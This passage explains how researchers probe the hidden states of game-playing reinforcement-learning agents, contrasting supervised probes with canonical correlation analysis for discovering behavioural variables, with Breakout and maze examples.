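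Naming the variables lets researchers predict a specific change in behaviour. Bush and colleagues sketch an example in Breakout, where one could probe for the bricks an agent will remove over the next ten hits and then steer it to drill through a different part of the wall. Elapsed time could be mistaken for a count of destroyed bricks, but it would not predict where the next hole will be.

With supervised probes, researchers have to guess the right variables and can compare only the ones they think of. Bush and colleagues also tried the direction in which the agent leaves a square and the direction in which a box arrives, and one-square probes predicted both less well than the original concepts. CCA can take all the candidates as columns of $Y$ and find the combinations that correlate most strongly with the hidden state.

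This is most useful when there are many correlated measurements of behaviour and no obvious label. If the maze network tracked only a route's overall direction, separate probes for hundreds of pixels could still do better than chance, because those pixels all vary with direction. A researcher could not tell from the scores that the probes were all using the same information. CCA would combine the shared variation into one or two modes. The researcher could then compare routes at either end of a mode, define a variable that captures the difference, and test it with a probe on new mazes.
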